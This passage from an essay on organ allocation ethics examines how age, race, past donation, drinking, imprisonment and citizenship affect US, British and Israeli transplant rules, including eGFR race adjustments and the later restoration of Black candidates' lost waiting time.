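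He suspects that officials accepted EPTS because it looks medical. In a formula that also includes diabetes and dialysis, age looks like another clinical fact. He calls this "an unfortunate triumph of form over substance", because both plans use age to estimate how long someone will live.

The officials' position has some support. When Congress passed the Act, a House committee complained of institutions that turn people away at a given age and "refuse to consider the merits of each case". Other facts can outweigh age under EPTS, as they did for the two candidates in OPTN's guide, whereas no fact about a patient's health could have moved that patient into the first group under the 15-year rule.

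This defence works only up to a certain age. Under the present formula and OPTN's 2025 conversion table, a candidate who has just begun dialysis and has no diabetes or earlier transplant leaves the top fifth at about 57. Candidates with any other combination of answers leave it earlier. EPTS therefore works like an age limit for anyone older than about 57, who cannot qualify however fit they are.

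### Accuracy and equal worth

Eidelson argues, second, that the legal test leaves out much of what people object to. A rule can predict well, serve a real purpose and still express contempt for the people it ranks lower. The longevity rule implies only that saving some lives yields more years. But he thinks the line between the worth of saving a person's life and the worth of the person is "very thin indeed", and that the public can easily miss it when the state puts older patients in a lower class.

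Using age to allocate kidneys can look like a judgment that older people are worth less. The US Environmental Protection Agency faced this objection after it valued saving the life of someone over 70 at about two-fifths less than the standard figure in two 2002 analyses. Older people, who did not dispute the life expectancy statistics, came to an agency meeting wearing price tags that read "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off". In 1986, the federal task force whose report shaped the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) had accepted that age predicts survival but urged "utmost caution", so that allocation would reflect medical judgments and not "judgments of social worth".

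Eidelson's view therefore allows a kinder explanation of the officials' choice. If the harm lies in what a rule expresses, including age in a clinical score may do less damage than openly stating an age band, even if the same patients lose out. But this protection depends on people not looking closely at the score. OPTN publishes the formula, so any patient of 60 can work out that no state of health would be good enough. Not everyone takes an age rule as an insult, either, and survey respondents often support giving age some weight.

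Courts are unlikely to rule on the use of age in kidney allocation. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that older people are not a "suspect class", so judges rarely examine age rules under the Constitution. Eidelson worries that this narrow legal test has also narrowed public debate. When the presenter of a local television report on the 2012 plan asked a lawyer whether it might involve age discrimination, the lawyer said no, because age is not a suspect class.

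### The case for older patients and the case for younger ones

The physician and bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross was prominent among those who called the 2011 plan discriminatory. Eidelson reports that she and the surgeon Richard Thistlethwaite argued that every candidate is entitled to an equal chance of getting a kidney, though not to one that will last equally long. By this principle, a rule may steer older patients towards older kidneys but may not reduce their chance of getting one. The 2011 plan fails this test because, in the simulation, the share of transplants going to people aged 50 and over fell from 57% to 46%. The 2012 plan does better. Friedewald told KFF Health News that, in simulations, more than half of kidneys would still go to people over 50.

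Ross and her colleagues defended an alternative that still used age. It combined equal opportunity with "fair innings", the idea that everyone has a claim to a reasonable span of life, so those who have had less of it should come first. This argument rests on fairness, so it would hold even if favouring the young saved no extra years. It also partly meets Grawe's objection. He had reached 54 before needing a transplant, and a patient whose kidneys fail at 20 has had far less life. Putting the younger patient first need not punish Grawe for his good habits. And since everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, an age rule can treat people equally over their whole lives in a way that a rule based on race or sex cannot.

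EPTS is a poor way to carry out the fair-innings idea, because it scores people on the years they are expected to have ahead rather than the years they have already had. A fair-innings rule would put the sick 22-year-old in OPTN's guide before the healthy 52-year-old. EPTS does the reverse, so defenders of the present system can't simply use the fair-innings argument to support it.

The committee relied mainly on years of life, estimating that the 2012 plan would yield 8,380 more life-years annually from the same supply of donors. It also expected more transplants for Black and Hispanic patients and for patients with hard-to-match immune systems. Sparing a young adult a second transplant also leaves a kidney for someone else.

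The published figure overstates the gain, however. OPTN multiplied the median lifespan after transplant by the number of recipients, which gave 11,531 × 11.82 ≈ 136,300 years under the old rules and 11,365 × 12.73 ≈ 144,700 under the new ones. These totals include years that the recipients would have lived on dialysis anyway, so giving kidneys to people with longer lives ahead of them raises the total even if the transplants add nothing. In the same simulation, the estimated median number of years that a transplant adds, compared with staying on the waiting list, was 5.01 under the old rules and 5.27 under the new. Multiplying these medians by the number of recipients gives a gain of about 2,100 years, a quarter of the published figure.

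Both calculations are rough, because medians can't be added exactly, but the gap between them reflects the change from LYFT to EPTS, which was made for simplicity. LYFT measured what a patient would gain from a transplant. EPTS leaves out how long the patient would live without one, so it favours patients with the best expected outcome rather than the largest gain, and Farah would now come before Eli.

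Some professional groups feared that the plan would also reduce the number of kidneys donated. If young adults could count on an excellent kidney from a deceased donor, their relatives might decide not to donate one. Living donations had fallen after OPTN gave children a similar priority.

These were all forecasts, and the results since 2014 are hard to compare with them. On the day longevity matching began, OPTN also started counting dialysis before registration as waiting time, raised the priority of patients with a high CPRA and offered the riskiest kidneys over wider areas. Any change in older patients' share of transplants therefore reflects the combined effects of all these rules. The simulations could separate some of these effects. Median lifespan after transplant stayed close to its old level, at 11.72 years, with the new waiting-time rule but no longevity matching, and rose to 12.63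 years in the run that added both longevity matching and the wider sharing.

### Scoring the age gap openly in Britain

Britain's kidney offering scheme, introduced in 2019, openly scores the difference in age between donor and recipient, which HHS had stopped OPTN from doing. British law leaves more room for this because, under the Equality Act, age is the only protected trait for which a body can justify direct discrimination, by showing that the treatment is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. An allocation body can therefore admit that it uses age and defend how much weight it gives it, without presenting age as a stand-in for heart disease.

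A points score can also avoid the fault that HHS found in the 15-year band. If the points change gradually with the age gap, a patient 16 years from the donor's age ranks only slightly below one 14 years away, and a long wait can make up the difference. The objection from equal worth still applies, since older patients can see in the published rules that their age counts against them for a young donor's kidney. But they can also see how much it counts, and no formula that appears to be about health excludes a patient of 60.

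## Race in kidney allocation

The US kidney ranking doesn't include a candidate's race, but until 2022 race affected it through estimates of kidney function. For adults who aren't on dialysis, waiting time starts when kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute, which hospitals usually estimate from a blood test. Several widely used formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result, so Black patients had to be sicker before their waiting time began.

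### How the adjustment delayed waiting time

Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine, so a high level in the blood suggests that the kidneys are filtering slowly. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is a measure of kidney function calculated from that level and the patient's age and sex. A normal eGFR for an adult under 60 is above 90.

OPTN (2022), in its proposal to change the rules, traces the race adjustment to the 1999 Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, which had 1,304 white and 197 Black participants. At the same directly measured kidney function, the Black participants tended to have more creatinine in their blood, so the researchers multiplied Black patients' estimates of kidney function by a fixed number. A second equation, CKD-EPI, followed in 2009, using more data but keeping a multiplier. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations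 Changed Kidney Transplant Access, With Pranav Garimella* (2026) gives the multipliers as 1.210 for MDRD and 1.159 for CKD-EPI.

Gloria, an invented patient, is Black, has registered for a transplant and isn't on dialysis. Each equation estimates her kidney function at 18 mL/min before the adjustment, and it is falling by 3 mL/min a year.

| Equation | Gloria's eGFR now | Unadjusted figure at which she qualifies | Waiting time lost |
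|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 18.0 | 20.0 | None |
| CKD-EPI (× 1.159) | 20.9 | 17.3 | 11 months |
| MDRD (× 1.210) | 21.8 | 16.5 | 14 months |

A white patient with the same blood test, age and sex would already be accruing waiting time. If Gloria's kidney function fell half as fast, she would lose twice as much waiting time, so the adjustment could delay patients with slowly progressing disease the most. Dialysis limits the loss because waiting time starts when dialysis does, regardless of eGFR.

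The overestimate could also delay diagnosis and referral, well before a patient was considered for the waiting list. One study that OPTN cites recalculated the eGFR of Black patients without the multiplier. A third of those already diagnosed with kidney disease moved to a more severe stage, and the eGFR of 64 patients fell from above 20 to 20 or below.

The evidence for the multiplier was weak. The Black participants in the original studies did not represent the wider Black population, and the researchers lacked data on diet, medicines and other illnesses that affect creatinine. Calculators offered only "Black" and "Not Black", with no option for people of mixed race. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) reports on 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease, who reached the threshold sooner without the multiplier.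 It also reports that the common estimates matched directly measured function poorly. This poor match undermines confidence in a correction of exactly 16%, but it also means that deleting the correction won't produce an accurate figure for any particular patient.

### The ban

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the question in 2020, and a committee of the House of Representatives began asking medical organisations what they intended to do. OPTN formed a working group in March 2021. That summer, it published a request for feedback to ask hospitals which formulas they used and what problems removing race from them might cause. Most respondents supported removing it.

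In September 2021 the task force recommended that every laboratory switch to a version of CKD-EPI refitted without race. OPTN chose a looser rule because better formulas were already in development. It wrote into its policy definitions that eGFR formulas "must not use a race-based variable" and let hospitals use any formula that complied. The ban took effect on 27 July 2022.

Some respondents feared that lower estimates would disqualify Black people who wanted to donate a kidney to a relative. This worry was serious because Black patients made up 31.5% of the waiting list in 2019 but only 13.1% of recipients of kidneys from living donors. OPTN answered that its policy already required living donors' kidney function to be measured, and that anyone the new estimate ruled out had probably been near the limit for safe donation. Others feared that the new formulas would underestimate Black patients'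 kidney function and lead to premature dialysis. OPTN replied that Black patients suffer more kidney failure and need earlier treatment. This answer is less convincing, because a group's higher risk doesn't show that an estimate is accurate for its members.

### Giving the time back

The ban did not restore the waiting time that people had already lost. A few respondents had asked in 2021 whether OPTN could restore it, and on 5 December 2022 the board voted unanimously to do so, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023). From January 2023 every kidney programme had a year to search its list for affected Black candidates and apply to have their lost time credited. Programmes must also assess everyone who has registered since.

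To get the credit for a candidate, a programme needs a record of a test result that was above 20 with the race-based formula and 20 or below without it. OPTN then moves the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that test.

Race is the first criterion. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) explains that hospitals assess candidates registered as Black or African American and that nobody else is eligible. So OPTN forbids hospitals to use race in estimating kidney function but requires them to use it in deciding who gets waiting time back. These rules are consistent because the formula used race to make a prediction about a patient's body, while the credit uses it as evidence of how a laboratory and a doctor treated the patient. That evidence is necessary because, as Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive, laboratory reports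 before 2021 typically printed two figures, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. An old report therefore doesn't show which figure the doctor relied on, but the patient's race usually does.

Recorded race is still only a proxy for that history. A mixed-race patient whose doctor used the higher figure would not get a review if the hospital had registered them as white. In June 2025 OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee asked the board to make hospitals document how they confirm each candidate's race, but it declined to require that patients validate the entry. OPTN could not have carried out the repair if it had stopped recording race when it banned race from the formula.

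### What the credit achieved

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national study of the credit in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. Using data from January 2022 to June 2025, they compared transplant rates before and after January 2023 among 181,314 adult candidates, 56,344 of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21.2 years. The median credit was worth almost as much in the ranking as being registered at the donor's hospital instead of 250 miles away.

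When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so the credit probably had little to do with the later decline.

The study found no significant change for other groups when the policy began. The interval ran from a fall of 1.8 per 1,000 to a rise of 0.7. (HealthDay (2026) prints the estimate as 0.6, but it must be −0.6 to be near the middle of that range.) According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed patients of other races.

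The study doesn't quite establish that other groups' transplant rate was unaffected. Black candidates made up 31% of the sample, so if all their extra transplants would otherwise have gone to other groups, the rate for those groups would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000. The interval makes a loss of that size unlikely but doesn't rule out a loss of 1 or 1.5 per 1,000. The overall transplant rate also rose during the study, which could have offset some of any loss.

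Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, had found a similar pattern with a different method. They compared Black candidates with other candidates who had similar characteristics and waiting times, in the 14 months before and the 14 months after the change. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose only for Black candidates. Deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between the groups, though most of the credited candidates were still waiting. By June 2025, 7,484 of them had received a kidney.

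Most Black candidates got no credit. Khazanchi told reporters that fewer than one in three had received any, and the researcher Jesse Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit in the first year, according to CU Anschutz. Dividing the 21,119 by the number of Black candidates in Khazanchi's sample gives a higher figure, 37%, presumably because the other two are based on different ways of counting candidates.

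Some patients without credit had lost no waiting time to the formula, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others had lost time but could not prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes 274 Black patients whom one hospital considered eligible. The hospital obtained credit for 109 of them. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and the remaining 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant. The credit repairs the harm from the formula, but it favours patients whose access to care was otherwise good, because those who rarely saw a doctor often lack the blood tests to prove their loss.

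### The case against race-conscious repair

Conservative legal groups have criticised a related policy, IOTA, a Medicare payment model for kidney transplant hospitals. The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty (WILL, 2024) objected to requiring hospitals to write "health equity plans" and called the aim of racially balanced outcomes unconstitutional. According to Fox News, America First Legal argues that the final version breaks civil rights law and "treats race as a substitute for medical judgment".

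These arguments apply less well to the waiting-time credit, because it sets no target for any group's share of transplants and requires each candidate to have their own test result. Still, its first step sorts patients by race, and the patients it moves down the list did not choose the formula. A defender can reply that some of those patients ranked higher than they should have because the formula put others at a disadvantage.

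The credit also does more than reverse the formula's adjustment for race. Among candidates who aren't on dialysis, only Black candidates with a qualifying test result can earn waiting time for the period before they register, even if a slow referral delayed others by years. OPTN in effect assumes that the formula caused the whole delay, although poor insurance or an inattentive doctor would have delayed some of these Black candidates anyway.

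OPTN could have avoided asking about race by moving every candidate's start date back to their first race-neutral eGFR of 20 or below. This would have covered the Black patients whom the formula delayed, but it would also have compensated many people for delays unrelated to the formula, so those Black patients would have moved up less relative to everyone else. The actual policy targets the wrong it is meant to repair more precisely, though it also credits some delays that had other causes.

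The Supreme Court has left some room for race-conscious remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Whether this formula broke the law remains in dispute. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* describes a proposed class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that ran OPTN under contract when hospitals used the formula. The suit alleges that UNOS prolonged Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment. UNOS has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate the score.

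OPTN's 2022 proposal partly supports UNOS. The rule on kidney waiting time set a threshold and let hospitals choose any formula, with or without race. But a separate rule, on priority for liver patients with a rare disease, specified a version of MDRD that included race. When the board approved the credit, its president said that the race-based calculation had "unfairly delayed care for many Black patients". The president thereby acknowledged the harm but did not settle who is liable for it. Laboratories calculated the figure and doctors relied on it, but patients lost their place in line only because OPTN's policy based waiting time on it.

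### The donor's race

The donor's race also affected the ranking, because KDPI included it until October 2024. According to the American Kidney Fund, including race could raise the score of a Black donor's kidney by up to 20%, and hepatitis C could have the same effect. A kidney that would otherwise have scored 75% could therefore score above 85%, in the worst band.

OPTN removed race and donor hepatitis C status at the same time, but for different reasons. New drugs had made the results of transplants from donors with hepatitis C similar to those from other donors, so hepatitis C status no longer predicted much. The Minority Affairs Committee argued that race, as a social category, is a poor proxy for genetic variation. This is an objection to the kind of evidence, so it would apply even if race still improved the prediction slightly. OPTN has not applied the same reasoning to age, which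 EPTS still uses as a stand-in for illness.

OPTN still collects donors' and recipients' race. Its measures for monitoring the new KDPI include transplant rates and the number of unused kidneys by race and ethnicity (OPTN, 2025).

### The federal rule on clinical tools

In 2024 HHS adopted a broader rule, 45 CFR 92.210, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Health programmes that receive federal money must not use patient care decision support tools to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (CustomsMobile, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). Providers also have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

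The rule doesn't ban race as an input, so OPTN's policy on eGFR is stricter on race. But the rule covers more features, because it also requires hospitals to consider age and sex, which eGFR formulas without race still use.

Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025. By then HHS had removed several compliance guides from its website and begun a large reorganisation, according to the American College of Radiology. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity. The ruling did not affect section 92.210, and HHS confirmed in the Federal Register in June 2026 that the provisions the court did not strike down remain in force.

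In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI, the main federal ban on race discrimination in funded programmes. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, reports that the change took effect immediately and without public comment. The change did not amend section 92.210, so hospitals must still look for tools that take race as an input, as the old eGFR formulas did. A formula that never mentions race but consistently underestimates how sick Black patients are would be harder to challenge under Title VI, unless someone could prove that its designers or users intended the result.

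## Conduct, contribution and social worth in organ allocation

Besides features that people don't choose, such as age and race, transplant systems have had to decide how to treat things that people at least partly choose, such as donating an organ, drinking heavily, committing a crime or moving to another country. Some of the rules fit the usual explanation that conduct counts only when it predicts how well a treatment will work, but others reward or penalise conduct that predicts very little about the outcome.

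### The Seattle committee

In 1960 the Seattle physician Belding Scribner invented a tube that stayed in a patient's forearm, so doctors could connect a dialysis machine without cutting open a new artery or vein each time. People whose kidneys had failed completely could now survive, but Seattle's machine could treat only three of them. The following year seven local people began choosing the patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*. They were a lawyer, a minister, a labour leader, a surgeon, a banker, a state official and a housewife, and they met in secret.

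Every patient the members considered was medically suitable and would soon die without dialysis. The members first limited places to Washington state residents under 45 and, on doctors' advice, refused children. They then listed the factors they would weigh: age, sex, marital status, number of children, net worth, income, emotional stability, education and occupation. They were given these facts about each patient, but with a file number in place of the patient's name.

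The committee had no formula, and its chairman called a vote only when he was sure of a consensus. Middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chances. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Seattle God Committee* (2011), described the preferred candidate as a hard worker who had succeeded at his job, went to church and joined community groups. A 1968 article in the *UCLA Law Review* called the region "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". John Darrah, the pastor on the committee, told the Los Angeles Times that the members were never conscious of such biases. Wealth could also count against a candidate, because Darrah had sometimes favoured patients with many dependent children over richer men whose families could manage without them.

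The lay members refused fewer people than their reputation suggests. Christopher Blagg, who later ran the kidney centre, estimated that they considered about 80 suitable patients between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. The doctors' criteria, which ruled out people with diabetes, probably excluded many more.

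*Life* magazine made the committee national news at the end of 1962. Seattle residents raised money for more machines, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it, which ended the need to choose among patients. Social worth has since become the standard example of a criterion doctors must not use. Under the American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), doctors should base allocation on medical need, including urgency and the likely size and duration of the benefit, and should not consider social worth, perceived obstacles to treatment or a patient's contribution to their own illness.

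### Past living donors in the United States

US kidney allocation openly rewards conduct only by giving priority to past donors. Donors of almost any organ qualify, but Temple notes that the priority excludes living donors of composite tissue, such as a uterus, and "domino" donors, who pass on an organ that surgeons remove during their own transplant.

A domino donor may save a life as surely as any other donor, but gives up nothing, because the organ had to come out anyway. Excluding these donors makes sense if the priority for past donors is a return for sacrifice. OPTN instead classifies the priority as "patient access", one of the purposes the Final Rule permits. This classification is awkward because a past donor isn't necessarily harder to match than anyone else, and although giving a kidney may contribute to later kidney failure, that can't explain the priority for someone who gave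 part of a liver.

The priority is also very large. In the four sets of draft weights for the planned single score, past donation has a weight of 0.096, almost the same as being a child. Waiting time has a weight of between 0.039 and 0.051, which a candidate receives in full after ten years. Having donated would therefore be worth between 19 and 25 years of waiting, and 90% of candidates have waited less than ten years.

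Elster's incentive argument is a better defence of this rule than "access", because the priority is a kind of insurance for potential donors who worry about needing an organ later.

### Israel's points for donors and their families

Israel extended the idea to people who have only promised to donate. Its parliament passed the law in 2008, and the transplant centre began applying it in April 2012. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public* lists the extra points.

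| Candidate | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Donated an organ while alive, or consented to donation from a dead close relative (or has a close relative who did either) | 3.5 |
| Registered as a donor at least three years before joining the waiting list | 2 |
| Has not registered, but has a close relative who registered at least three years before | 1 |

The three-year rule stops people from waiting until they fall ill to sign a donor card. According to slides from Sheba Medical Center, heart candidates in the first row go to the top of their urgency class instead of receiving points.

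The points affect many more cases than supporters suggest when they describe them as a tie-break between patients with similar medical need. In 2014, 30% of recipients got their organs because of priority, and in 2015, 32% did, according to the transplant centre's figures cited in *Incentivizing Authorization for Deceased Organ Donation With Organ Allocation Priority* (Stoler, Kessler and colleagues, 2016). In 2025, donor-card priority moved 131 patients up the list, according to IFCJ's *Israel’s Organ Transplant Waiting List Shrinks*.

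The reward seems to have changed behaviour. Stoler, Kessler and colleagues (2017) found in *Incentivizing Organ Donor Registrations with Organ Allocation Priority* that registrations rose when the government publicised the law. They rose even more in the two months before a deadline, after which new registrants would have to wait three years for priority. The rise before the deadline is good evidence that people wanted priority, since a general appeal to generosity has no deadline. However, registrations also rose when people could sign up online or at polling stations, although these options didn't change the priority rules.

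In Israel the family makes the final decision, even if the dead person registered as a donor. Families of adult residents agreed to donation in 45.0% of cases from 1998 to 2010 and in 55.1% from 2011 to 2015. At the old rate there would have been about 12 fewer donors a year. The estimated effect is smaller and less certain after allowing for a steady upward trend (odds ratio 1.37, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.87). Two national advertising campaigns also ran as the policy began, and the study had no comparison country, so nobody can separate the effect of the points from that of the publicity.

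Organs remained about as scarce relative to the population. Donors per million people rose from an average of 9.0 in the five years before the change to 9.2 in the five years after it. Stoler and colleagues point out that other things affect this figure, such as fewer traffic deaths, and think it would have fallen without the law.

Growth in registration accounts for only about 2 of the 10 percentage points by which consent rose, and most of the rise came from the families of people who had never registered. If the priority points were responsible for the rest, the strongest incentive was probably the 3.5 points for families who consent, yet ethicists find this kind of priority hardest to defend. Quigley, Wright and Ravitsky (2012), in *Organ Donation and Priority Points in Israel*, object to rewarding people for what their relatives do. People with more close relatives have more chances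 to qualify, and those with none can't qualify this way at all. Jacob Lavee, a heart surgeon who defends the law, has answered that anyone can sign a card and get more points than a relative's signature would bring. But a registered donor can still lose out on a kidney to someone who has 3.5 points because a dead brother's organs were donated.

People can also cheat by registering for the points and telling their families to refuse donation. Consent among the families of registered donors fell from 91.3% to 87.0%, which Stoler and colleagues say might reflect "fake" registrations. There were only 69 such cases in the later period, so the drop could equally be due to chance.

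Many Israelis hesitate to donate because they don't accept that brain death is death. *How did organ donation in Israel become a club membership model?* objects that policy makers stopped trying to reach them and instead built up solidarity among people who already accepted brain death. Where the doubt is religious, a donor card also becomes an unintended proxy for religion.

The law also awards points for consent that families gave years before the campaigns began. The incentive argument doesn't apply to those points, so only gratitude or reciprocity can justify them.

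### Six months without alcohol

In liver transplantation, a patient's drinking has mainly affected whether they can join the waiting list. Many US hospitals and insurers required patients with alcohol-related liver disease to stop drinking for six months first. OPTN never made this a national requirement, and a candidate's drinking history doesn't affect their place in its liver ranking. Doctors justified the six-month wait on the grounds that some livers recover once the patient stops drinking, and that a sober patient seems less likely to relapse and damage the new liver.

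Most people with severe alcoholic hepatitis that drugs don't improve die within six months, so the rule left them little chance of survival. *Early Liver Transplantation for Severe Alcoholic Hepatitis* (2011), by Philippe Mathurin and colleagues, tested an exception that gave 26 such patients early priority. After six months, 77% of them were alive, compared with 23% of similar patients who weren't selected. Three of the 26 later drank again. In 2018 Brian Lee and colleagues reported that 84% of 147 early recipients at 12 US hospitals were alive after three years.

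Later evidence on drinking is less favourable to early transplants. In a 2022 French and Belgian study by Alexandre Louvet and colleagues, 34% of early recipients drank again within two years, against 25% of those who had first been sober for six months. Heavy drinking was also more common in the early group, at 22% against 5%. Survival after the transplant was similar, though two years may be too short for the damage to show. Six months of sobriety therefore helps doctors somewhat in predicting future drinking, but so far it has been little help in predicting survival.

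Many hospitals have replaced the fixed period with assessments that are harder to check. Mathurin's teams chose fewer than 2% of the patients admitted with the disease, looking for supportive relatives and a commitment to stay sober. The good results therefore come from carefully chosen patients, selected partly through judgments about character and family like those the Seattle committee made.

### Prisoners

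OPTN's ethics committee holds that being a prisoner should not rule anyone out of consideration for a transplant, though consideration does not guarantee one. Hospitals should screen prisoners as they screen other patients, and the same ranking rules should then apply. Courts decide the punishment for a crime, and a transplant team has no authority to add to it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs is unconstitutional.

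The position is unpopular. Many people objected in 2002 when a California prisoner received a heart transplant, and many survey respondents would give a criminal record some weight. Seattle's committee had earlier faced a recommendation to bar anyone with a record. Darrah argued against it, saying that a person's present and future mattered more than the past, and the committee never returned to the question.

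A hospital can still ask whether the prison will bring the patient to appointments and who will supply the drugs after release. Both affect the outcome of the transplant, but they depend more on the prison than on anything the prisoner has done.

### Citizenship and residence

Seattle reserved its places for people from Washington state because their taxes had paid for the research, according to the medical magazine Proto (2020). Israel also limits transplants to residents. In the United States, by contrast, the policy set out in OPTN's *Ensuring Adherence to International Organ Transplantation Policy* forbids considering a candidate's citizenship or residency when allocating organs from deceased donors. A non-resident can therefore fly in, register at a hospital that agrees to list them and compete on the same terms as residents.

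In 1986 OPTN recommended that noncitizens make up less than 10% of a hospital's kidney recipients, and in 1994 it lowered the limit to 5% and extended it to all organs. Many hospitals hesitated to list local people whose immigration status was unclear because they feared audits. OPTN later switched to reviewing individual cases and publishing reports on travel for transplants.

The issue returned in December 2025, when *The New York Times* reported that more than 1,400 people had travelled to the United States for transplants over about a dozen years. They were a small fraction of all recipients, but in recent years they typically got organs faster than US patients. At one hospital in the Bronx, they received 20% of the lung transplants. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Smith, Schweikert Investigate Allegations of Foreign Nationals Jumping U.S. Organ Transplant Line* (2026) accuses tax-exempt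 hospitals of signing contracts with foreign governments and probably bypassing American patients. The committee demanded answers by 10 February 2026 and threatened subpoenas.

According to HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026), OPTN's president wrote to transplant directors on 8 June to remind them that contracts with foreign governments are forbidden, that doctors must refer each patient individually and that hospitals may use only clinical criteria when deciding whether to list someone from abroad. OPTN also set up a workgroup to review the policy. HRSA's list of OPTN news in November 2026 includes no decision from the workgroup.

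A ranking that ignores citizenship can't itself favour foreigners, so any advantage must come from elsewhere, such as the patients a hospital chooses to list, the urgency it claims for them or the organs it accepts. A ban on using residence in the ranking therefore doesn't settle the complaint. If OPTN wanted to prefer residents, it could justify this by the same reciprocity that supports donor priority, since residents may one day donate in the country and visitors almost certainly won't. That reasoning would apply to undocumented residents as well as citizens.

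### Does conduct count only when it predicts the outcome?

The usual explanation, that conduct counts only when it predicts how a transplant will go, works well for prisoners, who are assessed on their access to follow-up care and not on their crimes. It fails for past donation, which moves a candidate up without predicting anything about the transplant. A defender could limit the explanation to bad conduct and say that transplant systems may reward contribution but never punish fault. This distinction makes little practical difference in a ranking, because moving one candidate up moves others down. An Israeli who never signed a donor card can miss out on a kidney that goes to someone who did, just as if the transplant centre had deducted two points.

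Alcohol is a harder case, because the six-month rule was presented as a way to predict the outcome. But doctors have treated other self-inflicted liver damage differently. Overdoses of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) are the leading cause of sudden liver failure in the United States, and some are deliberate. These patients can go straight to the top of the liver list if the hospital's assessment supports it, without having to go six months without another overdose. They would die before the six months were up, as would most people with severe alcoholic hepatitis. Addiction does give doctors more reason to expect a relapse, but prediction doesn't fully explain why overdose patients got an individual assessment while drinkers got a fixed delay. Blame probably explains some of the difference.

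People can also present a judgment of worth as a prediction. According to Proto, one member of the Seattle committee wanted to count a man's church work because "moral strength" would help him endure overnight dialysis twice a week. Almost any opinion about character can be phrased as a prediction like this. The committee had no evidence that churchgoers did better on dialysis, whereas OPTN at least checks EPTS against how long past recipients lived and publishes the result.

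### Choosing whom to put on the list

Hospitals still make untested judgments of this kind when they decide which patients may join the waiting list. A patient referred for a kidney has blood tests, scans and cancer screening, often over several months of visits between dialysis sessions. The hospital then decides whether to list them, and OPTN's ranking applies only to listed patients.

Most US adults referred for a kidney transplant in a recent study had not joined the waiting list. In *Evaluating Barriers to Kidney Transplantation in the United States*, Donnelly, Patel and colleagues followed 720,348 adults whose doctors referred them between 2014 and 2025. Of these, 48% began an evaluation, 19% joined the waiting list and 10% received a transplant, according to HealthDay's *Many Referred for Kidney Transplant Do Not Even Initiate Evaluation* (2026). (NYU Langone Health's press release,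 *Reducing Barriers in the Evaluation Process May Improve Access to Lifesaving Procedures*, reverses the paper's figure, giving 48% as the share who never began an evaluation.) About six in ten of those who began an evaluation had therefore not joined the list, though some of the recent referrals may still do so.

Patients were less likely to progress towards the waiting list if they were older, poorer, unmarried, severely obese, native Spanish speakers or living in a rural area. The reasons hospitals recorded included failure to meet their criteria, the patient's own decision, loss of contact, insurance problems and death, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Kidney Transplant Referrals Show Significant Attrition Before Waitlisting*.

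Marital status was on the Seattle committee's list and isn't used in the US ranking, but it is still associated with who gets a chance at a kidney. The researchers suggest that patients without much support struggle to make repeated trips. The records can't separate that from a hospital's reluctance to accept these patients, so the association doesn't show that hospitals think less of single people. A transplant team has a medical reason to ask who will drive the patient home and notice missed pills. But if it refuses patients because they have no one to do this, it comes close to relying on the "perceived obstacles to treatment" that the American Medical Association rules out.

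A patient's chance of being listed also depends on the hospital. Donnelly and colleagues found that some centres evaluated and listed patients at rates far below the national average, and they think smaller centres may be more cautious because they have fewer resources. Patients whom a hospital turns away never enter the ranking, so OPTN can't detect bias against them by comparing transplant rates among the candidates on its list.

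## Asking people which features should count

The Seattle committee picked its own features, and OPTN's committees pick theirs before they invite comments. Some researchers have tried asking people first, in surveys designed so that an algorithm can use the answers. They have to decide which features may count and how much weight each should get, and these questions need different evidence. Someone who thinks a criminal record should never affect a transplant wants it excluded, not given a low weight, because even a tiny weight decides the case when two patients are otherwise tied. Researchers have mostly worked on measuring weights, and have often chosen the features quickly or left the choice to a committee.

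### From a list of features to a tie-break

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked both questions in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) and built the answers into an algorithm. In kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software picks the swaps because there are too many possible combinations for people to search.

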